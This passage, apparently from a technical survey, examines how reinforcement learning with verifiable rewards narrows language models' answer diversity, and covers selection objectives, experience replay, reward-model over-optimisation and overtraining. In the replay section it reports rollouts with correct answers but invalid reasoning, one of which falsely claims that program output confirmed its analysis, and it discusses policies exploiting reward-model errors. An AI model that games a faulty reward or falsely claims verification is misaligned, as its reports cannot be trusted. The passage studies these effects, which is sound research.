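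This protection depends on the policy making the same mistake repeatedly. If the same 0.70 is spread over 70 different wrong answers and the group contains six of them, Z′ is about 1.10 and B falls to 0.091. A policy that is usually wrong, but in varied ways, can therefore also lose correct answers, so over-sharpening can happen on hard problems as well as easy ones.

### How far a real training step departs from the theory

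The theorems assume a fixed list of distinct kinds of answer whose probabilities can change independently. Real rollouts run to thousands of tokens, and two solutions may share most of their steps, so reinforcing one can also help the other. The batch-optimal formula is exact for an objective that uses each answer's probability. Fan and colleagues' objective uses the logarithm of that probability, so the formula only approximates the optimum, and the figures in the example are an illustration rather than a prediction.

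A real update also moves the policy only a small part of the way toward the batch-optimal policy. Fan and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, one step gives a weighted geometric average of the two policies, in which the batch-optimal policy's weight is the learning rate times β. If that weight is 1%, B's probability falls from 0.1000 to 0.0999, and the next group may well contain B and raise it again. One unlucky group therefore has little effect unless the losses accumulate.

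These losses can accumulate even without unlucky sampling. In the model with one score per answer, the exact average step over all possible groups, from the same starting point and with a learning rate of 1, raises B's score by 0.065 but raises the probability-weighted average score by 0.105. An answer whose score rises by less than the average loses probability, so B becomes less likely even when sampling is perfect. This is consistent with the unlimited-sample theorem, which describes the optimum under a KL penalty, not how training gets there. Many recipes have no KL penalty and therefore no such optimum.

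Group size has a less obvious effect. A group with identical rewards causes no update, so it can't harm B. The harmful case is a mixed group without B. If B has probability b and all correct answers together have probability p, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give its probability as

(1 − b)ᴳ − (p − b)ᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

This is the chance that a group contains no B, minus the chances that it contains only other correct answers or only wrong ones. The table compares the formula's values at p = 0.70 with their measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

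| Group size | Mixed group misses B (b = 0.10) | Mixed group misses B (b = 0.01) | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 41% | 87% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 19% | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, a common choice, and the risk for a rare answer also peaks at a medium size. The two match only loosely, because the size at which the risk peaks depends on b and p, which vary between problems and change during training. Still, the measurements show that more rollouts per problem do not always preserve more variety.

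### How the loss spreads to other problems

All problems share the model's weights, so an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. When the update is small, the change in the score of an answer to a second problem depends on how closely the direction that favours that answer aligns with the directions that favour the reinforced rollouts. Answers that resemble the reinforced ones gain the most. Because probabilities must add up to 1, answers whose scores rose only a little may become less likely than before. The theorem assumes that the directions for related problems never oppose each other, that the similarity between answers shrinks by a constant factor from one problem to the next, and that every answer resembles itself more than it resembles any other.

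A small classifier trained on classes of cat illustrates both effects. Each input was a fixed list of four numbers, such as (0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1) for a Persian and (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.1) for a Siamese. For 500 steps the classifier was shown only the Persian and rewarded equally for the labels "cat" and "Persian". It always ended up using only one of the two, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups delayed this collapse but never prevented it. Normalised advantages slowed it compared with raw rewards, while an optimiser with momentum, which carries past updates forward, caused it within 20 steps.

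The probability of labelling a Siamese correctly also fell, although training never included one. It fell faster when the two inputs were more alike and when groups were larger. This shows that updates spread between related inputs, but it is weak support for the theorem. "Siamese" is a wrong label for a Persian, so training penalised it directly, whereas the theory is about correct answers that become less likely because the group did not contain them. The results also don't match the predicted effect of similarity. In the theory, the effect grows with an input's similarity to itself divided by its similarity to the other input. According to the paper's main text, this ratio rises as the inputs become more alike, but the values in the appendix are 1.72 for the least similar pair and 1.38 for the most similar, which had the fastest decline.

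Better evidence comes from language models. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training problems a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number solved by drawing equally many answers from the original model. Reinforcement learning solved more problems at first but fewer in the end. A problem the model has never solved gives no reward signal, so if training on one problem did not affect the others, the model would keep answering it as before and could not fall behind. The trained model also gave fewer different answers to the unsolved problems than the original model did, so the narrowing must have come from updates on other problems.

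Training on one kind of task can change how a model handles quite different tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a request for facts about axolotls that a model should answer with a single tool call. The base model made the call correctly. A version trained on mathematics made the same call, but then invented further interaction with the tool and repeated its calls, which made the response wrong. This is only one case, and the model lost a skill in it, which is different from losing variety in its responses.

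Pass@k can fall even when each problem has only one correct solution. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes with one accepted path each, and pass@k still fell early in training. At the end of training with GRPO, pass@1 ranged from 65.6% to 75.8% across group sizes and pass@256 ranged from 67.3% to 76.9%, so 255 extra attempts added little. The models had come to put nearly all their probability on one answer per maze, whether or not it was correct.

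### Giving more weight to rare successes

If frequent successes drive this narrowing, one remedy is to reduce their influence. Fan and colleagues multiply the advantage of each correct rollout by the number of wrong rollouts in its group and leave the wrong rollouts' advantages unchanged. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 7 for a problem solved once and 1 for a problem solved seven times.

This inverse-success weighting does not directly fix the A/B example. The multiplier there is 2, so A gets twice the reinforcement, and the batch-optimal formula puts B at 0.058 instead of 0.082. The method can protect B only by making easy problems a smaller part of the whole update. It still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 64.2% to 65.6%, and its pass@8 from 71.3% to 73.8%. On MATH-500, the weighting raised pass@8 from 91.4% to 94.5%, while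 removing the easiest quarter of the training problems, a cruder form of selection, raised it to only 92.1%. These are the best scores from checkpoints taken every 50 steps, so they don't show whether the weighting prevents a later decline.

Plyusov and colleagues instead multiply all the advantages in a group by

(1 − success rate in the group)^γ

usually with γ = 0.5. For the A/B group the multiplier is √0.25 = 0.5, which limits B's fall to 0.092. They compared this focal weighting with other remedies on the same 7-billion-parameter model, with groups of eight. The out-of-domain tests cover science questions, instruction following and logic puzzles.

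| Training method | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Out-of-domain pass@1 | Out-of-domain pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% | 18.7% | 59.9% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
| GRPO, focal weighting | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

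Focal weighting raised pass@256 in mathematics by 6.2 points, but lowering the learning rate to match its average reduction in advantages raised it by 5.1. Most of the gain may come from taking smaller steps rather than from choosing which problems to emphasise. The weighting has a clearer benefit out of domain, where it added 7.4 points and the lower learning rate added only 2.0. It also raised pass@256 in both settings for all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms.

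Both methods weight whole problems, but A and B compete within a single problem. Lochab and colleagues shift part of the advantage from common correct rollouts to rare ones without changing the total. This raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points on three models, while pass@1 changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points. The share of mathematical expressions unique to one correct rollout also rose from 0.182 to 0.215, which is more direct evidence of variety than pass@k. But the method can only reweight answers in the group, so it cannot reinforce B when B is missing.

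### Sampling more varied answers

Fan and colleagues therefore also change how the policy samples. They train a second network to predict which answers have appeared often, and subtract a fraction of its scores from the policy's scores when generating rollouts. Answers that have become rare are then sampled more often than they would be from the policy alone. In the cat experiment, inverse-success weighting alone only delayed the collapse, and adding the second network stopped it. On the 8-billion-parameter language model, the second network raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points on four benchmarks, but generating rollouts took five times as much computation.

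Song and colleagues count final answers, which takes less compute. An answer that has appeared n times for a problem gets a bonus of 1/√n. Used alone, the bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from it worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until an answer has appeared four times and negative after that.

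Penalising answers that recur within a group raised the average number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems but made no difference on solved ones. Late in training, it gave better pass@k at large k than the counting method. Both methods compare only final answers, so they can help a model find a solution it has never reached, but they can't preserve different derivations of the same answer.

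### Penalties, entropy bonuses and clipping

The remaining remedies limit how far or how fast the policy's distribution can change. In the A/B example, raising β from 1 to 5 would limit B's fall to 0.097. In the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues, the KL penalty raised mathematics pass@256 from 64.1% to 72.0%, above the original model's score, and hardly changed pass@1.

But a penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference can prevent it from learning something new. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a model of 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to change what it had learned to predict. With the standard penalty, the model often returned to its original probabilities on these tokens. Weakening the penalty wherever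 the reference model was uncertain improved results considerably. The model and task are tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

An entropy bonus directly rewards unpredictable text to prevent entropy collapse, a rapid fall in entropy to a very low level, after which the policy hardly varies its answers. But entropy is only a rough guide to useful variety. *RAGEN-2* found that entropy can stay high while the model's reasoning stops depending on the problem. A bonus can also make wrong answers more varied instead of correct ones. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, the bonus raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, and the variety of correct answers fell from 0.182 to 0.154.

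Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested what causes entropy to collapse. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Entropy fell almost to zero in the first model and stayed high in the second. The second model was penalised for mistakes but never reinforced for successes, yet its average accuracy in mathematics still rose from 20.4% to 42.7%, close to the 45.0% reached with full GRPO. This is good evidence that reinforcing successes drives the narrowing, and that much of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on it.

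Reusing rollouts narrows the model further. When Jin and colleagues made four updates from each batch instead of one, training reward rose and accuracy in mathematics improved by 0.9 points, but pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Training on subsets of similar problems also led to lower entropy than training on random subsets of the same size in all but one comparison, so a selection rule that keeps choosing the same kind of problem may lower entropy too.

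Clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, also affects entropy. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, the update stops reinforcing a token of probability 0.60 once it passes 0.72, and a token of probability 0.01 once it passes 0.012. The upper limit therefore reduces entropy by letting the probability of rare successful tokens rise only slightly. The lower limit increases entropy by stopping further reductions for tokens with negative advantages. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves both effects for random rewards under certain conditions. DAPO raises the upper limit to counter entropy collapse.

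Clip-Cov, a more selective method, restricts updates only for tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning for language models, explains that these are the tokens where training reinforces a choice the model already favours. In the results below, from Jin and colleagues, accuracy is averaged over 64 answers per problem, and the out-of-domain tests are coding and instruction following.

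| Training method | Entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% | 52.5% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 49.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% | 51.1% |

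Clip-Cov raised pass@64 in mathematics by 4.5 points without reducing accuracy. A related method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to the same tokens. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, KL-Cov raised pass@64 on two models and lowered it slightly on a third.

### When lower entropy goes with better performance

In the same table, plain GRPO has by far the lowest entropy and the best out-of-domain accuracy. Its out-of-domain pass@64 is also higher than that of the three methods meant to preserve variety. During training on mathematics, accuracy on the coding test rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. For instruction following the correlation was +0.63, so entropy alone doesn't predict performance on other tasks. A model can also improve without losing entropy. With the adaptive bonus, which switches on only when entropy falls below a set level, entropy stayed near its starting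 value while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising.

In ordinary training, a change in entropy always comes with information about which answers are right, so their effects are hard to separate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, removed that information by rewarding answers at random, with a probability of one half. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved in the unclipped runs and could decline in the clipped ones. An 8-billion-parameter model, however, improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as its updates became too large, so clipping is still useful for stability.

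These gains don't show that the models learned mathematics from coin tosses. Researchers suspect that some models had seen MATH-500 problems before, although Chen, Li and colleagues argue that this can't explain all the gains. Their experiments show that entropy and accuracy can move together or in opposite directions. They suggest that concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers helps when a strong model trains on easy data, because those answers are already correct, but may otherwise reinforce mistakes. When they trained on harder AIME problems instead, two stronger models still improved at first, while the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated with little overall gain.

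## How selection changes the goal and magnifies reward errors

Plain RLVR maximises the average success rate over the training problems. A rule that favours some problems over others makes training maximise a different function of the success rates, and a model can do well on that function while doing poorly on part of the training set.

### The goal behind a selection rule

The gradient of a problem's success rate p, written ∇p, is the direction of parameter change that raises p fastest. Plain training averages ∇p over all problems. Some rules multiply each problem's gradient by a weight f(p), either directly or by sampling the problem in proportion to f(p). By the chain rule, f(p)∇p is the gradient of F(p), where F is the integral of f from 0 to p. Training therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of F(p) instead of the average of p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et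 al., 2026) summarizes this result as "Every sampler is an objective". The total of the weights shifts as the policy improves, but *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that this affects only the size of a step, not its direction.

Take a rule that draws problems in proportion to their reward variance, p(1 − p). Its goal is

F(p) = ∫₀ᵖ u(1 − u) du = p²/2 − p³/3

Multiplying by 6 gives 3p² − 2p³, the probability that at least two of three attempts are correct. A trainer who samples by reward variance is therefore maximising this probability. Rare successes count for little under this goal, since a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time gets at least two of three attempts right only 2.8% of the time.

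Even without selection, the average update already contains the factor p(1 − p), multiplied by the difference between the average directions of correct and wrong rollouts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that this product equals ∇p. Training without selection therefore optimizes average success, and the goal changes only when a rule applies p(1 − p) a second time.

GRPO changes the goal even when it draws problems uniformly. Its division by the standard deviation turns ∇p into ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the matching goal:

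F(p) = ∫₀ᵖ du/√(u(1 − u)) = 2 arcsin √p

The table compares how much the same ten-point improvement is worth under each goal, with every goal rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Change in success rate | Average success | Sampling by p(1 − p) | GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.205 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.064 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.205 |

Sampling by variance neglects the easiest and hardest problems. This matters more for the hard ones, where the model still has almost everything to learn. GRPO's division has the opposite effect and gives too little weight to progress on medium problems. But *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes GRPO as favouring medium problems at the expense of hard ones. Both descriptions are right, because ∇p contains the factor p(1 − p), so medium problems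 still tend to move the weights most even after the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, removes the difficulty bias that the division causes.

The arcsine goal applies to very large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups. With eight rollouts, its weight on ∇p is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and never exceeds √7, or 2.65. At p = 0.05 the weight is 2.5, compared with 4.6 in the large-group formula. In practice, GRPO's goal is therefore closer to average success than the arcsine is. DAPO's filter doesn't change the goal further, because it only rescales the update.

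Other rules are designed to give hard problems more weight. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers and averages over them, maximizes a function close to log p, where p is the problem's success rate, so it weights each problem by about 1/p. But *Reinforce-Ada* points out that a small group of samples often contains no correct answers to a hard problem. The estimated success rate is then zero, and the problem's gradient vanishes instead of growing.

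Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of goal matters much. All these functions rise with p and peak at p = 1, so a model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum under any of them. They compare the debate to arguing over two standard loss functions for classification. Their argument holds for a run that ends with every problem solved, but real runs stop well before that, and Davis and Recht accept that the choice may affect the path training takes. Under variance sampling, the slope of F is zero at p = 0, so a problem that starts there can stay there for the whole run.

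### Problems that no correction can restore

A trainer can sample informative problems and still optimize average success by correcting for the selection with importance weighting. If uniform sampling would draw a problem with probability u and the selection rule draws it with probability q, multiplying its update by u/q restores the original average. Sampling in proportion to p(1 − p) draws a problem at p = 0.5 about 25 times as often as one at p = 0.01, so each update from the harder problem needs about 25 times the weight. These occasional large updates make training noisier.

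If q is zero for a problem, the problem is never drawn, so there is no update for the weight to multiply. This can easily happen when p is estimated from rollouts, because a hard problem often shows no successes, and a strict rule then never draws it again. The corrected average covers only the problems that remain. Drawing a tenth of each batch uniformly keeps q at or above u/10, so every problem can still be drawn and no weight exceeds 10. Some schedules phase the correction in gradually during training.

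### Selecting lucky results

Any rule based on estimated success rates favours problems on which the policy happened to do well. Suppose 1,000 problems all have p = 0.05 and the policy attempts each of them eight times. About 57 will show two or more successes, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. A rule that selects problems of medium difficulty will pick those 57, although they are no easier than the others and the policy will average about 5% on them in the next eight attempts. With a perfect verifier, the main harm is that the selection is wasted, but some of the lucky successes will be correct answers reached by guessing or through errors that cancel out.

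An imperfect verifier makes it worse. Assume that it accepts every correct answer and also 2% of wrong ones.

| | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Rollouts that are wrong but accepted | 1% | 1.98% |
| Share of accepted rollouts that are wrong | 2% | 66% |
| Chance that a group of eight has an accepted rollout | 99.7% | 21.5% |

The same verifier is almost harmless on the medium problem but mostly misleading on the hard one. With a perfect verifier, only 7.7% of the hard problem's groups would contain an accepted rollout, so most groups that pass a filter for mixed rewards pass because the verifier accepted a wrong answer. When a group of eight has a single accepted rollout, that rollout receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible, and two times out of three its answer is wrong. The inverse-success weighting of Fan and colleagues, which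 multiplies a correct rollout's advantage by the number of wrong rollouts in its group, would make that advantage seven times as large. If the accepted mistakes have something in common, reinforcing them makes them more frequent, and the false-positive rate rises above 2%.

Luck can also come from the task itself, as when a model predicts uncertain events by stating a probability. For such tasks, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO inflates the estimated advantage of overconfident predictions, and that this bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident. Without the division, the updates are roughly unbiased and the trained models' predictions are well calibrated.

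### Replaying past successes

A lucky success does more harm when training uses it many times. Ordinary RLVR discards each rollout soon after generating it. Experience replay, an old reinforcement learning technique, stores rollouts and trains on them again later. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that selects which rollouts to replay.

1. Ordinary training runs alone until the policy succeeds in more than 35% of its attempts on a batch, because successes from a weaker policy are often of poor quality.
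2. The program stores the correct rollouts for each problem and sorts the problems by their latest success rate. It retires a problem once all of its rollouts are correct.
3. Half of each update batch comes from the store. The program favours problems with a success rate near 50%, and for each one it takes the stored success with the lowest entropy under the current policy.
4. The policy writes seven new rollouts for the problem, and these form a group with the stored one.

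The preference for medium difficulty comes from a preliminary experiment. Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on easy, medium and hard problems, grouped by success rate. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.3% for medium problems, 41.6% for hard ones and 41.1% for easy ones. The lead for medium problems was less than a point, and training on all the problems gave 45.3%, three points more than training on medium problems alone.

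Low-entropy rollouts are preferred because invalid reasoning went with higher entropy. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether rollouts with a correct final answer had reached it through valid reasoning. Program code in answers to mathematics problems was a good marker of invalid reasoning. On medium problems, answers with code had twice the entropy of those without (0.14 against 0.07), and the judge accepted the reasoning in 54.5% of answers with code and 64.7% of those without. On hard problems, it accepted 47.4% with code and 56.1% without, so even without code it rejected the reasoning behind more than four in ten correct answers. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about odd and even numbers, then added a program and wrote that the output confirmed its analysis, although the output proved nothing.

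Zhan and colleagues report that replay can spread such habits in what they call a snowball effect. The policy imitates a flawed success from the store and writes more answers like it, some of which enter the store. They trace their models' use of invalid code to high-entropy rollouts in the store. However, the figures on code come from the preliminary runs, which had no replay, so they show that flawed successes exist but not how fast they spread. Replaying the highest-entropy successes gave 46.0% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for the lowest-entropy ones and 45.3% for no replay, so any snowball effect was too small to cancel the benefit of replay.

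Even these differences may be partly noise. The bell-shaped weighting in step 3 is nearly flat, because its standard deviation is 1 while success rates only range from 0 to 1. Problems solved once in eight attempts get 93% of the weight of problems solved four times. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 increases this only to 97%, yet average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.2%. A two-point gap between almost identical settings suggests that the three-point gain from replay is uncertain on this model, and the ranking of medium, hard and easy problems even more so.

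The evidence for replay is stronger across models. Accuracy in mathematics rose in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. On science and general-knowledge questions, the average gain was 7.6 points, but most of it came from a single base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had collapsed under ordinary training. Without that model, the average gain was 3.2 points. Llama solved so few problems that ordinary training gave it almost no signal, and replaying its early lucky successes kept it learning.

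When three quarters of each batch came from the store, replay no longer helped, and accuracy was 44.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Bringing back a tenth of the retired problems every 25 steps to guard against forgetting lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 45.3%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that solved problems take up places in the batch that more informative ones could fill.

### How stored rollouts grow stale

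Stored results come from earlier versions of the policy, and the success rates are the first to go out of date. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that on a large dataset, the policy may improve substantially before training returns to a given problem. A problem that the policy solved twice in eight attempts on the first pass may now be easy, but a selection rule based on the old success rate would still treat it as informative.

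The text of a stored rollout also goes out of date, because an earlier policy wrote it. Importance weighting has to correct for this by multiplying the rollout's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small changes compound. For a 1,000-token answer, the ratio is about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more probable, and 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less probable. A few stored rollouts can then dominate an update while the others contribute very little.

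ExGRPO handles this by replacing each token's ratio w with w/(w + 0.1), which never exceeds 1. A token that has become ten times less probable gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the policy can still learn from steps it is now less likely to take. This reweighting mattered more than any other part of the method. Without it, entropy dropped early and average accuracy fell to 41.2%, well below that of ordinary training.

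Zhan and colleagues prove that exact importance weights would make replay unbiased, but the proof assumes that a stored rollout is an ordinary sample from the old policy. In practice, the store holds only correct rollouts, and the program picks the one with the lowest entropy. Wrong answers are never replayed, so weighting cannot correct for their absence, just as it cannot correct for problems that a sampling rule never draws. The seven new rollouts in each group supply some of the missing wrong answers.

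### Exploiting a correct reward and exploiting a faulty one

Even with a correct verifier, training can reinforce answers that already earn reward too strongly, which is called over-exploitation. The reinforced answers are all correct, but the model becomes less likely to produce other correct answers, as in over-sharpening, or gets worse at abilities that the training problems don't test. A more accurate reward is the direct remedy for over-optimisation, where the reward is faulty, but it would not help with over-exploitation because the reward is already accurate.

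Over-optimisation is best known from reward models, networks trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use them where no program can check the result. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable with reward models because a learned score only approximates what people want. A reward model also keeps supplying signal when a verifier would stop, because it nearly always scores one answer slightly above another, and GRPO's division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

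The classic measurements are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. A policy then optimised the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

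best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given distance.

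Part of the gap is the selection of luck again. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected share of an answer's lead that is real is

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When true quality and reward noise have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in true quality. This kind of noise slows the rise in true quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must involve a different form of noise or another kind of error.

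Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, locate the damaging errors among the highest-scoring answers. They rank the original policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the reward model gives the same spread of scores but may put them in the wrong order. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for that reward model gives an answer with score u a weight proportional to exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, an answer at the very top gets 148 times the weight of one in the middle. Their formula gives these win rates against the original policy when the reward model ranks a fifth of the answers in reverse:

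| Penalty β | KL divergence | Correct ranking | Bottom fifth reversed | Top fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.0% |

Errors at the bottom hardly matter, but errors in the top fifth produce the familiar rise and fall, even though the reward model ranks everything else perfectly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that one language model writes and another uses to check answers. The first rubrics agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Revising the rubrics to distinguish between the two answers in each of four pairs of very good answers raised these figures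 to 68.9% and 49.2%. In long runs on medical and financial questions, the win rate under the first rubrics peaked early and fell quickly. Under rubrics revised with several varied pairs, it did not decline until late in training.

The experiment supports the theory, with some reservations. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, although scores on a separate medical benchmark also improved, from 0.300 to 0.351. Drawing the four pairs from a wider range of models slightly lowered agreement on strong answers (to 47.9%) but produced better models after training, so accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain the results. The theory also implies that selecting rollouts for extreme scores is risky. PODS keeps the rollouts with the greatest contrast in reward, so if its rewards came from a learned model, it would favour the answers whose scores are most inflated.

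More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise, but the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

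## When training gains stop carrying over to new problems

A model can overtrain even with an accurate verifier and no selection. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 140 steps, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. For the first five epochs, the success rate on the training problems and the score on the held-out MATH-500 test rose together. Over the remaining 15, the training success rate climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, but the MATH-500 score stayed near 72%.

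The damage is clearer on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and MinervaMath (undergraduate problems in mathematics and science). The table averages the two.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five epochs, pass@1 rose by almost 11 points and pass@256 fell by 4.5. Over the other 15, pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.6. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, meaning updates made after the measure of interest has stopped improving, so when it begins depends on the measure. Someone who samples one answer per problem would waste only computing time by training to epoch 20, but someone who samples 256 would already get worse results at epoch 5 than before training.

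As the policy improved, problems with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% of the training weight to 64.3%. This run appears to use REINFORCE, since its final scores match those listed for that method. REINFORCE here gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a running average over all problems. When the overall success rate is 77%, that average is 0.54, so every correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.46, even on a problem the policy always solves. In GRPO, a group of eight correct rollouts has no effect. But GRPO's pass@256 also fell below the original model's on every benchmark in the same paper, so these updates can't be the whole cause of the decline.

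### Problems gained and lost

An average score can hide gains and losses on individual problems, so Chen and colleagues tracked each problem in the two harder benchmarks and AIME 2025. Before training, the model failed 265 of these 976 problems in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. After epoch 20, it solved 38 of the 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711.

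Some of these changes are due to luck, because a problem with a success rate of 0.3% has about an even chance of showing no success in 256 attempts. But if training had changed nothing, about as many problems would have been gained as lost. Four times as many were lost as gained, and 32 of the lost problems had been solved at least five times before training. If a problem's success rate stays the same and it is solved five times across two sets of 256 attempts, the chance that all five successes fall in the first set is only 3%.

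The evidence for new abilities is much weaker than the evidence for losses. The number of newly solved problems was higher early on, at 70 after epoch 2, and Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR does extend what a model can solve but that overtraining hides the gain. But the model solved 43 of those 70 problems only once in 256 attempts, and only three of them five times or more. A few problems probably did become solvable.

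### Why most updates cannot raise pass@256

Chen and colleagues explain the losses with a calculation. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ = 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

which is 1 for all practical purposes. Raising the success rate from 1/8 to 1/2 would quadruple pass@1 on this problem and leave pass@256 where it was. In general, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. On this view, every update on a problem with even one success is overtraining as far as pass@256 is concerned, and only problems with no successes can still contribute.

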